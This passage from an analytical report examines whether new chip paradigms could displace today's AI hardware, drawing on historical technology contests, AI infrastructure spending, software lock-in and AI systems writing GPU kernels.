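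The switch still hurt IBM, which laid off half its workforce in New York's Hudson Valley. Until its chips caught up, IBM linked several machines to serve its largest customers, according to Tech Monitor's *IBM unveils its new generation G5 S/390 mainframes*. Many of these customers instead bought from Hitachi, which had kept a fast bipolar model. The journalist Timothy Prickett Morgan reported that Hitachi's share of the computing power sold to the biggest users rose from 5–10% to about half.

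IBM could survive those years because its new machines ran the old programs. They used a different type of transistor but kept the basic instruction set that IBM had introduced in 1964, so a bank could replace its hardware without rewriting 30 years of software. Itanium, by contrast, changed the instruction set but not the type of transistor.

### Microprocessors against vector supercomputers

The fastest scientific computers of the 1970s and 1980s were vector machines, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. Cray's companies and a few others built them from custom parts. A four-processor Cray Y-MP took up most of a living room and used about $10,000 of electricity a month, by Microprocessor Report's estimate.

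In 1989 Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory predicted that within five years microprocessors would match the individual processors in supercomputers at a far lower price. Fun in Space's *The Vector Wall* attributes the supercomputer makers' trouble to releasing a new generation only every three or four years.

Brooks was slightly early on speed. In 1995 a single microprocessor was still at most half as fast as the best custom processor, but the gap no longer mattered because buyers could combine thousands of microprocessors. The US Department of Energy ordered a machine from Intel for nuclear weapons simulations with 9,000 Pentium Pro chips, which Intel also planned to sell in personal computers. The machine was to perform 1.8 trillion operations per second and cost $46 million, or about $5,100 per processor for the complete system. A specialist manufacturer had to recover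 its design costs from a few dozen customers, while Intel could spread its own over millions.

Software slowed the change because programmers had to divide each calculation among many processors. The new machines became practical only as compilers got better at helping with this. Some problems could not be divided well, so a small market for vector machines remained. But scientists who needed more computing power had a strong reason to rewrite their programs, and government laboratories could pay for the work. The first microprocessor appeared in 1971, about 24 years before Intel's order.

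### How GPUs took over neural network research

The GPU brought back the vector machine's main idea, performing the same operation on many numbers at once, in a product for video games. Neural network researchers had needed such hardware for years. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) explains that they had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs multiplied matrices too slowly to train networks with many layers. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, and others built parallel computers such as the Connection Machine. None of these had enough customers to pay for repeated redesigns, whereas GPUs did because millions of people bought them to play games.

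Researchers began running neural networks on GPUs in about 2004. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford University reported that a GPU trained one type of network up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core CPU, which cut the time for a large model from several weeks to about a day. A better-tuned CPU program would surely have narrowed the gap. Hooker compares a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognise cats with one a year later that did the same task on two CPU cores and four GPUs. The later team actually needed three such machines to train a network of that size, compared with about a thousand machines for Google.

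In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, an image recognition network, in less than a week on two gaming GPUs that cost about $500 each. In the field's main competition, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. This result soon led most of the field to adopt both neural networks and GPUs.

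By Hooker's figures, CPU performance rose about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, or a doubling every three years. But GPUs used the same silicon technology, so they improved too, and their lead over CPUs did not shrink while researchers learned to use them.

Switching to GPUs was also unusually easy. A GPU plugs into an ordinary computer and works alongside the CPU, which still runs everything else. In 2009 few companies depended on neural networks, so there was little existing software to preserve, and one student could rewrite a training program in a few months. Nvidia had made this easier by releasing CUDA in 2007. GPUs therefore overcame much weaker lock-in than their challengers face today.

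### Nuclear reactors and the first customer

Private buyers decided most of these contests, but in nuclear power a government chose first. Nearly all the early American power stations used light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow down neutrons. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (working paper 1988, published in final form 1990), Cowan notes that light water is considered inferior to some alternatives and attributes its dominance to the US Navy's decision to develop it for submarines. The first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, sailed in 1955. When electricity companies became interested in reactors, light water had a long head start, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready.

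Further public support then widened the lead. According to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), a government demonstration programme brought manufacturers and electricity companies together to create a market. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete plants at a fixed price, which removed much of the risk for buyers and won both companies their first full-scale commercial orders.

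Of these cases, light-water reactors fit Arthur's model best, because all the competing technologies were new and an early order could decide which one won. They are weaker evidence that the market made an avoidable mistake, because light water's supposed inferiority is not enough to meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test. Public money did much less for gallium arsenide computers, which faced an established technology that was still improving quickly.

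### What the winners had in common

| Rival and incumbent | Promised advantage | Incumbent's pace | Money and software at stake | First demonstration to volume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium arsenide and silicon | Electrons 5 times faster | Transistors per chip doubled every 2 years | New factories; $5.47m for one early project | 1965; never in mainstream computers | Lost |
| Josephson junctions and bipolar silicon | 3–6 times faster at equal power | Largest IBM mainframe rose from 5 to 24 MIPS, 1980–82 | $20m a year; new factories | 1966; never | Lost |
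| Itanium and x86 | $28bn of sales forecast for 2004 | Transistors per chip doubled every 2 years | Billions of dollars; all x86 software | Launched 2001; never reached the forecast volume | Lost |
| CMOS and bipolar silicon | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 4 years | Unaffordable next bipolar factory; old software still ran | 1963 to mid-1990s | Won |
| Microprocessors and vector machines | Equal speed within 5 years, far cheaper | New generation every 3–4 years | $46m for one large machine; programs rewritten | 1971 to mid-1990s | Won |
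| GPUs and CPUs in neural network research | Up to 70 times faster | Doubling every 3 years | About $500 per GPU; small research programs | About 2004 to 2012 | Won |
| Light-water and other reactors | None; many thought it inferior | All designs were new | Navy programme, then fixed-price plants | 1955 to mid-1960s | Won |

Whether a rival succeeded depended on how fast it improved compared with the incumbent. *Rebooting Neuromorphic Design* (Ganesh, 2020) calls Moore's law a "shield" for conventional transistors, reflecting a common explanation that rivals lose because the incumbent improves while they are being developed. This fits gallium arsenide and Josephson junctions well, but bipolar chips, vector machines and CPUs lost even though they also improved while their rivals caught up. CMOS began six times slower than the incumbent and won because it improved faster. A Josephson computer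 would have begun three times faster but was expected to lose ground every year. A one-off speed advantage is therefore weak evidence that a new kind of chip will succeed, unless the advantage is very large or the chip can keep improving at the incumbent's pace.

Another explanation is that winning technologies start in a profitable niche. Watches and personal computers supported CMOS, games supported GPUs, and submarines supported light-water reactors. Josephson computing had no such market and relied on continued funding from IBM and the National Security Agency. A profitable niche is not enough, however, unless it pays for progress on the same problem that the larger market needs solved. Gallium arsenide had a profitable niche in radar and phone chips, but those sales did little to solve the problem of making large digital processors. Gamers and researchers both wanted more parallel arithmetic,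 so the GPU improvements that gamers paid for were also useful to researchers.

Reuse of existing factories looks like the strongest of the three patterns. CMOS mainframes, clusters of microprocessors and GPUs all used manufacturing that other customers were already paying for, while gallium arsenide and Josephson junctions each needed their own manufacturing process. Reuse also explains much of the difference in pace, because a chip made in a standard factory benefits from every improvement there. Itanium shows that access to the right factories is not enough if customers must give up their software. The pattern suggests that rival paradigms have better prospects if today's chip factories can make them with small changes than if they need new materials or extreme cold.

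### How much can famous cases show?

Six computing cases cannot prove much. Four of the six rivals could use existing silicon factories, and all three winners are among those four. If factories made no difference and three of the six rivals won at random, all three winners would still come from that group one time in five. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because historians already knew who had won when they looked for patterns.

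The sample also favors famous cases, because expensive failures leave archives and magazine articles but most unsuccessful technologies leave little record. IBM had already tried to build a superconducting computer with an earlier switch, the cryotron. About 100 people were working on it by the end of 1956, and IBM gave up in 1965, but hardly anyone now counts it as a separate failure. Adding such cases would make rivals look less likely to succeed.

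Other omissions have the opposite effect. The computer industry has changed the physical basis of its hardware at least twice. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in the 1950s and 1960s, and silicon memory replaced tiny magnetic rings in the 1970s. These changes were so complete that they get little attention as contests. Leaving them out might suggest that such changes never happen, because the three successful rivals in computing all stayed with digital silicon. But both changes came when the industry was much smaller and had far less invested in existing technology.

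The six cases are also not independent, because silicon's exceptionally long run of improvement helps explain almost all of them. Together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. They are a good guide to what happens while silicon keeps improving quickly, but not to what would happen if that improvement stopped.

Finally, a failure may be temporary. In 1990 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, whom Mody quotes, listed Josephson logic and the battery-powered car among ideas that had deserved a proper trial, and warned that the decision to drop them "may not last forever." Electric cars now sell in the millions. A comeback like that would matter for AI timelines only if it came soon enough, and past delays have been long. CMOS took about 30 years to get from the laboratory to the largest mainframes. Even GPUs, which were already in mass production, took about eight years to gain acceptance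 in a small research field.

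## How much has been invested in AI chips, and what does the money lock in?

Today's AI chips have far more money behind them than the hardware in any of those earlier contests. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect their capital spending on servers, buildings and other long-lasting assets to reach $720–740 billion in 2026. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. But the total is a poor measure of lock-in, because a rival paradigm could use some of what the money buys, and today's chips will soon be a small part of a much larger stock.

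### Are the trillions spent or planned?

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, gives the forecasts by company: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. By the end of September, the four had spent over $515 billion of this. None has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. This is plausible, since it would be a rise of about 37%, and their third-quarter spending grew 84% over the past year. But the spending is getting harder to fund, as the cash left over after capital spending fell to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion the year before.

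Whether "trillions" describes money already spent depends on what is counted. Fitzgerald's lifetime total for the four companies is over $2 trillion, about a quarter of it from 2026, but this includes everything they ever built, even Amazon's warehouses. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending. A narrower count in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) puts the total at more than $1 trillion.

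The chips themselves have cost much less. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware and related services came to about $264 billion between February 2022 and October 2025, according to the company accounts collected in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Including other makers' chips, the world had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI chips by late 2025. Spending trillions on chips alone is probably still only a plan.

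Much of the rest goes on buildings. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as saying that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in computing infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. Microsoft's split a year earlier was about even, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Servers also include parts other than accelerators, and one estimate in Epoch AI's methodology puts the price of a server with eight H100s about 38% above that of the eight chips alone. On these figures, accelerators account for roughly two-fifths of the investment.

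### How much capacity exists, and who has it?

The research group Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing capacity from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, it divides the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. This measure does not account for memory, so it is a better guide to training than to inference.

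Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of these were running, since new chips take time to install. Quarterly sales are doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at this rate, chipmakers will sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the total to about 53 million. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but this may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had brought in no revenue by July.

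Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that Nvidia supplied 61% of new capacity in the first nine months of 2024, Google 13%, Amazon 12%, AMD 10% and the Chinese company Huawei 4%. Amazon's share was probably smaller, because Epoch AI later cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million (*Changelog*). Google's share has since risen. By the end of 2025, Google had TPUs equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, about a fifth of all the capacity sold.

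TPU production then surged. Broadcom, which handles the physical design and manufacturing of TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing capacity equaled that of 2 million H100s, which was twice the capacity shipped the previous quarter and half that of all the TPUs Google had at the start of the year. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion a quarter, and Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that the company expects rapid growth to continue. But the whole market was also growing quickly. If it stayed on trend, TPUs made up a little over a fifth of the roughly 9 million H100-equivalents sold that quarter, about the same as their share of the existing stock. Any shift among these five makers would, in any case, remain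 within the incumbent platform.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, and Chinese companies just over 5%. These estimates exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a later count based on customs records, puts China's share of the capacity sold since 2022 at about 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing, so if a better kind of chip appeared, the companies they rent from would bear most of the loss on the old ones. Long rental contracts could still delay a switch.

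### When is it worth scrapping a working chip?

Money already spent on a chip is a sunk cost, so the owner should replace a working chip only if a new one's full cost, including its purchase price, is below the old one's running cost for the same work. A company adding capacity would have to buy either chip, so it compares their full costs.

An H100 bought for $25,000, roughly the average price implied by figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, costs $5,000 a year over five years of use. The chip draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $1,000 a year. Ignoring staff and repairs, the full cost is about $6,000 a year, of which $1,000 is the running cost.

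Suppose a rival chip does the same work for $3,000 a year, everything included. Anyone buying new capacity would save half by choosing it over an H100. But an owner who scrapped a working H100 for it would pay $3,000 a year instead of $1,000. The rival would have to cost less than $1,000 a year, a sixth of the H100's full cost, before owners had reason to scrap working chips.

A shortage of electricity makes scrapping old chips more attractive. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that the company had been short of space and power for its chips, not of chips, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. If an H100 earns $6,000 a year at a site with no spare power, a new chip that does three times the work on the same power would earn $18,000. Replacing the H100 would then pay if the new chip's purchase price came to less than $12,000 a year. At that limit, the purchase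 price and electricity together come to about $4,300 a year for each H100's worth of computing, over four times the usual threshold. But so far, demand has kept old chips valuable. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

For new capacity, a rival has to beat the price that Nvidia would charge if it faced serious competition, which may be far below today's. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the H100's successor, costs about $6,400 to make, while Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang announced a price of $30,000–40,000. Nvidia could halve that price and still charge more than twice what each chip costs to make. Large customers have already bargained for lower prices. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could credibly threaten to buy TPUs instead, even though it had not yet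 installed any.

### How quickly does new capacity swamp the old?

Owners may keep their old chips and still have mostly new ones a few years later. If sales grow 2.5-fold every year, the running total of everything sold grows at the same rate. The total two years ago was therefore 1/2.5², or 16%, of the total today. Even if nobody has retired a single chip, only 16% of capacity is more than two years old. The result depends heavily on growth:

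| Growth in sales | Over 1 year old | Over 2 years old | Over 3 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year, no retirements | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 1.5-fold a year, no retirements | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| None, chips retired after 5 years | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The actual stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was slightly younger than the first row implies. It had tripled in a year, so only a third of it was more than a year old. Accounting for retirements would make it only a little younger, because Epoch AI estimates a chip's likely life at three to six years and few of the chips in use are that old.

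At the present rate of growth, installed chips are a weak barrier to rivals. A rival that won every new order from today would have 84% of the world's capacity in two years, even if nobody scrapped any existing chips. Buyers also get frequent chances to reconsider. Google used to introduce a new TPU every two years and has moved to two in one year, according to Peddie's *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI*.

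But the same growth raises the amount a rival must produce, so a small manufacturer can easily fall behind. If total sales stay on trend, a rival entering the market in January 2027 would have to deliver about 14 million H100-equivalents to account for a tenth of all capacity by the end of that year. That is slightly more than all makers combined sold in 2025. Reaching a tenth a year later would take two and a half times as many.

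### What could a rival reuse?

| Asset | Would it carry over to a rival paradigm? |
|---|---|
| Data centre buildings | Mostly, if the machines fit normal racks and cooling |
| Power connections | Yes |
| Chip factories | Only for designs that standard silicon processes can make |
| Advanced packaging lines | Only for chips that need the same kind of assembly |
| High-bandwidth memory | Only for chips that store data in it |
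| Installed accelerators | No |
| Contracts for particular chips | No, until they expire or the parties renegotiate |

Buildings and power are the most useful to a newcomer. They last much longer than chips, and some of Microsoft's leases run for up to 20 years. Where power is scarce, they even help a rival chip that does more work per watt, because its customers could expand without waiting for a new grid connection. A machine that must stay near absolute zero would still need its own cooling equipment.

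Existing factories are harder for a rival to use. TSMC, which makes both GPUs and TPUs, could in principle make a rival's chips if they used its standard processes, but the rival would be competing for production with some of the richest companies in the world. Epoch AI found that the tightest limits in 2025 were on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the later step that joins the memory to the processor. Such memory costs about $10–20 per gigabyte, so the 141 gigabytes in an Nvidia H200 cost roughly $1,400–2,800. A chip that needed neither this memory nor advanced packaging would avoid the worst shortages, which is a real advantage for designs that calculate inside their own memory.

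Purchase contracts are harder to escape, because they commit money the companies have not yet spent. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its capital spending for the year. These cover energy and other supplies as well as computing equipment, so only part ties Alphabet to its present chips. Broadcom, with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, plans to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first gigawatt came with $35 billion of financing, and at that rate 20 gigawatts would require $700 billion. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* describes planned deliveries to Anthropic of 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. One of Anthropic's supply agreements for TPUs runs through 2031, according to *Broadcom to Supply 3.5GW Google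 TPU Compute for Anthropic Starting 2027*.

The parties could renegotiate, and some of these figures are supplier forecasts rather than firm orders. Even so, if a rival chip were ready in 2027, its most obvious customers would already have promised much of their next two years' spending to digital chips.

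## How strongly do software and algorithms tie AI to its present chips?

Software ties developers to a chip because a program tuned for one chip may run slowly on another, or not at all. This tie has weakened a lot between digital chips in the past year. Large developers run their models on several makes of chip, and AI systems now write much of the low-level code needed to switch chips. Algorithms tie AI to its present chips more strongly, because better software cannot make today's models run on hardware that cannot do their arithmetic accurately.

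### From model code to chip

A researcher describes a neural network in Python, and several layers of software turn that description into work for a chip.

| Layer | What it does | On an Nvidia GPU | On a Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | Describes the network | Python | Mostly the same Python |
| Framework | Supplies ready-made operations | PyTorch | PyTorch or JAX |
| Compiler | Combines operations and translates them for the chip | TorchInductor | XLA |
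| Kernels | Do the arithmetic on the chip | CUDA or Triton code, Nvidia's libraries | XLA's output, or Pallas code |

Suppose a model's code multiplies two matrices and then sets every negative number in the result to zero. The framework recognises both operations. The compiler may merge them so that the chip doesn't have to write the product to memory and read it back between them. The kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, cuts the matrices into tiles that fit in the chip's fast internal memory and shares them among the arithmetic units. The best tile size depends on the chip, which is one reason a good kernel for one chip can be a poor one for another.

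CUDA sits at the bottom of this stack. It includes a language for writing kernels, a compiler, and libraries Nvidia has tuned for years, such as cuBLAS for matrix multiplication. Most researchers never write CUDA code but depend on CUDA through PyTorch. Meta designed PyTorch around Nvidia's GPUs in 2016, and by some accounts developers now use it for more than 85% of AI applications, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold*.

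The cost of switching is mostly engineers' time, and it hardly depends on how many chips the developer buys. Suppose porting the software takes 50 engineers one year at $400,000 each, or $20 million. A company about to spend $10 billion on chips recovers that if the new chips are 0.2% cheaper. For a start-up with a $10 million chip budget, the port costs twice as much as the chips. CUDA therefore locks in small customers much more than large ones.

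### What the 2023 portability study found

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how well the main frameworks worked on different chips. They took the 20 most-used functions from each of PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, plus a random sample from every level of popularity, about 65 per framework in all. They ran the functions' own tests on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google TPU v3.

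On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed some or all of their tests, compared with 8% on the GPU. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones. The most common cause of failure across the frameworks was a missing kernel. Of the 43 PyTorch functions timed on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. JAX, which Google developed with TPUs in mind, had a failure rate of only 3% on the TPU, and 92% of its functions ran faster there than on the GPU. PyTorch's problems therefore came from its software support for the TPU, which it provided only through a separate add-on, rather than from the chip itself.

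The slowdowns exaggerate how much a real model would slow down on a different chip. The tests were tiny, so fixed delays such as compiling code and moving data could account for most of the measured time. Sorting a list took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. A convolution, which is a heavier operation, took 46 milliseconds on the GPU and was only 1.5 times slower on the TPU. A training run repeats the same step for weeks and incurs many of the fixed delays only once. The failure rates are better evidence of lock-in, because a missing function stops the program.

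Both sets of figures are now out of date. In October 2026 Google released TorchTPU, open-source software that makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) write in *TorchTPU* that the aim is to let a developer change one setting to "tpu" and leave the model's core logic alone. Wheatley reports that in the same week Amazon announced similar software for its Trainium chips and contributed code to PyTorch that separates some features from Nvidia's hardware.

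Some of the old difficulties remain. In April, Google's engineers were still trying to avoid recompiling programs whenever the length of the input changed. Mince and colleagues had identified this recompiling as a cause of slowness three years earlier. The engineers also found that many models fix the width of their attention heads, a component of language models, at 64 numbers, while current TPUs multiply most efficiently at 128 or 256. Such models will run on a TPU but leave some of its capacity unused. Developers can now reuse the upper layers of the software stack, but custom kernels are still specific to the TPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*.

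### The hardware lottery

Lock-in also affects which algorithms researchers try. Hooker, who also worked on the portability study, argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available software and hardware, an effect she calls the "hardware lottery."

Neural networks lost this lottery for decades, partly because of programming languages. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic, meaning that programs applied explicit rules. Its main languages, Lisp and Prolog, were good for logic but awkward for neural networks. Companies sold Lisp machines, computers built to run Lisp quickly. The Connection Machine of 1985 had thousands of processors working in parallel, which is what neural networks needed, but Hooker notes that its design favoured logic programming. Its maker went bankrupt after government funding ran out.

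The Lisp machines also show that dedicated hardware is not enough to keep an algorithm in use. Cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook them in the late 1980s, interest in symbolic AI fell, and the market for the machines collapsed. Chips built for matrix multiplication would run the same risk if a much better algorithm needed a different kind of computation, although far more money now depends on them.

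Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, an image recognition design that was meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of its steps do not reduce to large matrix multiplications. It may have been a good idea held back by the hardware, or it may have been a bad idea. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

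### Did transformers win on merit?

The same doubt applies to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. Earlier recurrent networks read a text one token at a time, so a text of 1,000 tokens took 1,000 steps in sequence. During training, a transformer compares all the tokens with one another in a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, presented faster training as one of the design's main advantages. Chip designers then adapted to the transformer, and Nvidia's H100 has a "Transformer Engine" that manages low-precision arithmetic for it.

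Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that GPU economics made the transformer "the path of least resistance rather than the principled choice". Seol mainly compares transformers with convolutional networks, which learned to recognise images from much less data because they assume that nearby pixels are related.

But convolutional networks, including AlexNet, run very well on GPUs, so hardware alone can't easily explain why transformers overtook them. Fishman and Hancox-Li report that by 2022 transformers held the top five places on the largest image classification benchmark and also led in object detection and speech recognition. Fishman and Hancox-Li leave open another kind of path dependence, in which transformers improved faster because more researchers were working on them. Transformers probably beat convolutional networks mostly on merit, though GPUs probably were part of the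 reason they beat recurrent networks.

In a fair test, researchers would train a transformer and a rival architecture on the same data, at several sizes, with similar effort on tuning each. They could then compare accuracy per operation as well as accuracy per hour on a GPU. Suppose the rival needs half as many operations for the same accuracy, but a GPU runs those operations at a tenth of the speed. Training the rival would take five times as long, so most researchers would drop it, even though it would train in half the time on a chip that ran both equally fast. If the rival kept a large advantage per operation as the models grew, that would be strong evidence of a hardware lottery. If the transformer were more accurate per operation as well as per hour, new hardware would be much less likely to displace it.

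### How far has the tie to Nvidia loosened?

The largest developers use TPUs and Trainium, which shows that advanced AI does not need CUDA. Anthropic alone runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta uses a mix of Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own chips, partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier.

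Inference has been easier to move to other chips than research. A finished model uses a fixed set of operations, so engineers need to tune only the kernels for those operations. Researchers keep trying new designs and need a wide range of functions to work. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, give this as the reason Trainium succeeded in inference first. They tested its new PyTorch software for a couple of weeks and liked it, but found it "nowhere close" to the maturity of CUDA.

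Portable software also makes it easier for smaller developers to use other chips. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can now run PyTorch models on TPUs without changes to their code. The software company Modular says it reached leading performance on AMD's MI355 chip in two weeks (Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355*). But it had already spent several years building a compiler designed for portability, so the two weeks cover only the work of adding one more GPU.

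### Can AI systems write the kernels?

Writing kernels is a task unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check the work. It runs the new kernel on test inputs, compares the outputs with those of a trusted version, and times both. The AI can then revise its code and try again.

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), the broadest of the recent tests, tested AI systems on writing kernels for 210 operations on an Nvidia A100, an older GPU. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right in one attempt, and 87% as an agent that could test and revise its code for up to 30 minutes. Its correct kernels ran at 78% of the speed of existing ones on average, but at only 51% for operations from cuBLAS. The slower cuBLAS kernels matter because a port that halves the speed of matrix multiplication could nearly double the number of chips a developer needs. For specialised operations that vLLM uses,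 the agent got 68% right and matched the speed of existing kernels.

Success on Nvidia chips did not always carry over to others. An agent called AutoKernel got 87% of 110 operations correct on Nvidia, but only 25% on a GPU from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. That chip's less mature tools may explain the drop as much as the agent's own limits do. In a study by Zang and colleagues, specialised agents used about five million tokens for each working kernel. That comes to around $7 at the study's average price, since it used over 15 billion tokens in total for about $20,000. The researchers call the process costly, but an engineer's time would cost far more.

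Other results vary widely with the task and the model. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists three systems that solved every task in one level of the KernelBench test on an A100. Their average speeds were 2.7 to 3.6 times that of PyTorch, though PyTorch was running in its basic mode, which executes operations one by one. In *AMDKernelVault* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 translated PyTorch operations into AMD's kernel language. Its code compiled 75.5% of the time but was correct only 24% of the time. A much smaller model reached 34% correct after training on AMD examples, so GPT-5's low score was partly due to a lack of such training. Stronger models have come out since GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so these scores are best read as a lower bound for current models.

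Outside benchmarks, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get prompt processing for one model working on AMD's MI355X GPUs, and wrote almost all the kernels itself, according to *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026). The job would previously have taken up to 12 months. Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this to investors before its stock market listing and described the resulting speed as usable. Prompt processing covers reading the user's text but not writing the answer, which memory speed limits. Still, Anthropic evidently trusts the approach, since it plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of newer AMD GPUs, according to AMD.

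As code becomes easier to produce, chips to test it on become the scarce resource. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that AMD's engineers lack GPUs because one person may now run dozens of agents, each of which needs hardware. AMD has less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia sets aside for internal development. A start-up with a few prototypes of unfamiliar hardware would be far worse off.

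### Where cheap porting ends

All these results are about moving software between digital chips. Two digital chips that do the same calculation give the same answer, apart from small rounding differences, so an AI system has a correct result to aim for. Rounding can still cause failures. In the 2023 study, about a fifth of PyTorch's test failures on TPUs came from the chip's less precise number format, though neural networks usually work well with that format.

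| Destination | What has to change | Is better software enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Another digital accelerator | Compiler and kernels | Yes |
| Optical or analog chip that multiplies matrices | Compiler, kernels and often the model's training | Only if the model tolerates the chip's errors |
| Spiking chip | The network, and often how it learns | Usually not |
| Quantum computer | The whole algorithm | No |

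Optical and analog chips add physical noise that varies from run to run. If each of 100 layers added an independent random error of 1%, the combined error would be about 10%, because it grows with the square root of the number of layers. Real networks can dampen or amplify such errors, so engineers have to test each model to know whether it still works well enough. If it doesn't, they must retrain the model or improve the device, and a better kernel may not help.

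Spiking and quantum hardware may have no equivalent of the operations that today's AI code uses. AI systems could help invent new algorithms for these machines, but that is open-ended research, and their success at writing kernels is little guide to how long it would take. Easier porting therefore most helps the rivals that closely reproduce the arithmetic of digital chips. A spiking chip would need an advantage large enough to justify developing new models.

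## How much further can today's chips improve?

Today's chips will probably keep improving quickly for several more years, although some of their largest recent gains cannot be repeated. Since 2022 Nvidia has made its chips faster mainly by using less precise numbers and joining more silicon together. Better transistors have contributed little. The pace of improvement determines how long a rival's head start would last. If the incumbent's performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, a rival that is ten times better today will lose its advantage in under six years. If doubling takes five years, the advantage will last almost 17.

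### What Nvidia and Google have planned

In March 2025, Nvidia published a schedule for the generations after Blackwell Ultra, whose main chip is the B300. The speeds below are Nvidia's own figures for a whole rack running inference with 4-bit numbers. A die is a single piece of silicon, and one GPU can contain several.

| Generation | Planned release | Dies per rack | Speed relative to Blackwell Ultra |
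|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 144 | 1 |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 144 | 3.3 |
| Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | 576 | 14 |
| Feynman | 2028 | Not stated | Not stated |

The step from Rubin to Rubin Ultra increases the speed of a rack fourfold in one year, almost entirely by putting four times as many dies in it. Each die is hardly any faster. Nvidia expected the Rubin Ultra rack to draw up to 600 kilowatts, more than four times as much as a Blackwell Ultra rack. The step from Blackwell to Rubin improves the chip itself more. According to Nvidia's January 2026 specifications, a Rubin GPU has 1.6 times as many transistors as a Blackwell GPU, 2.8 times the memory bandwidth and 3.5 times the speed in 4-bit training.

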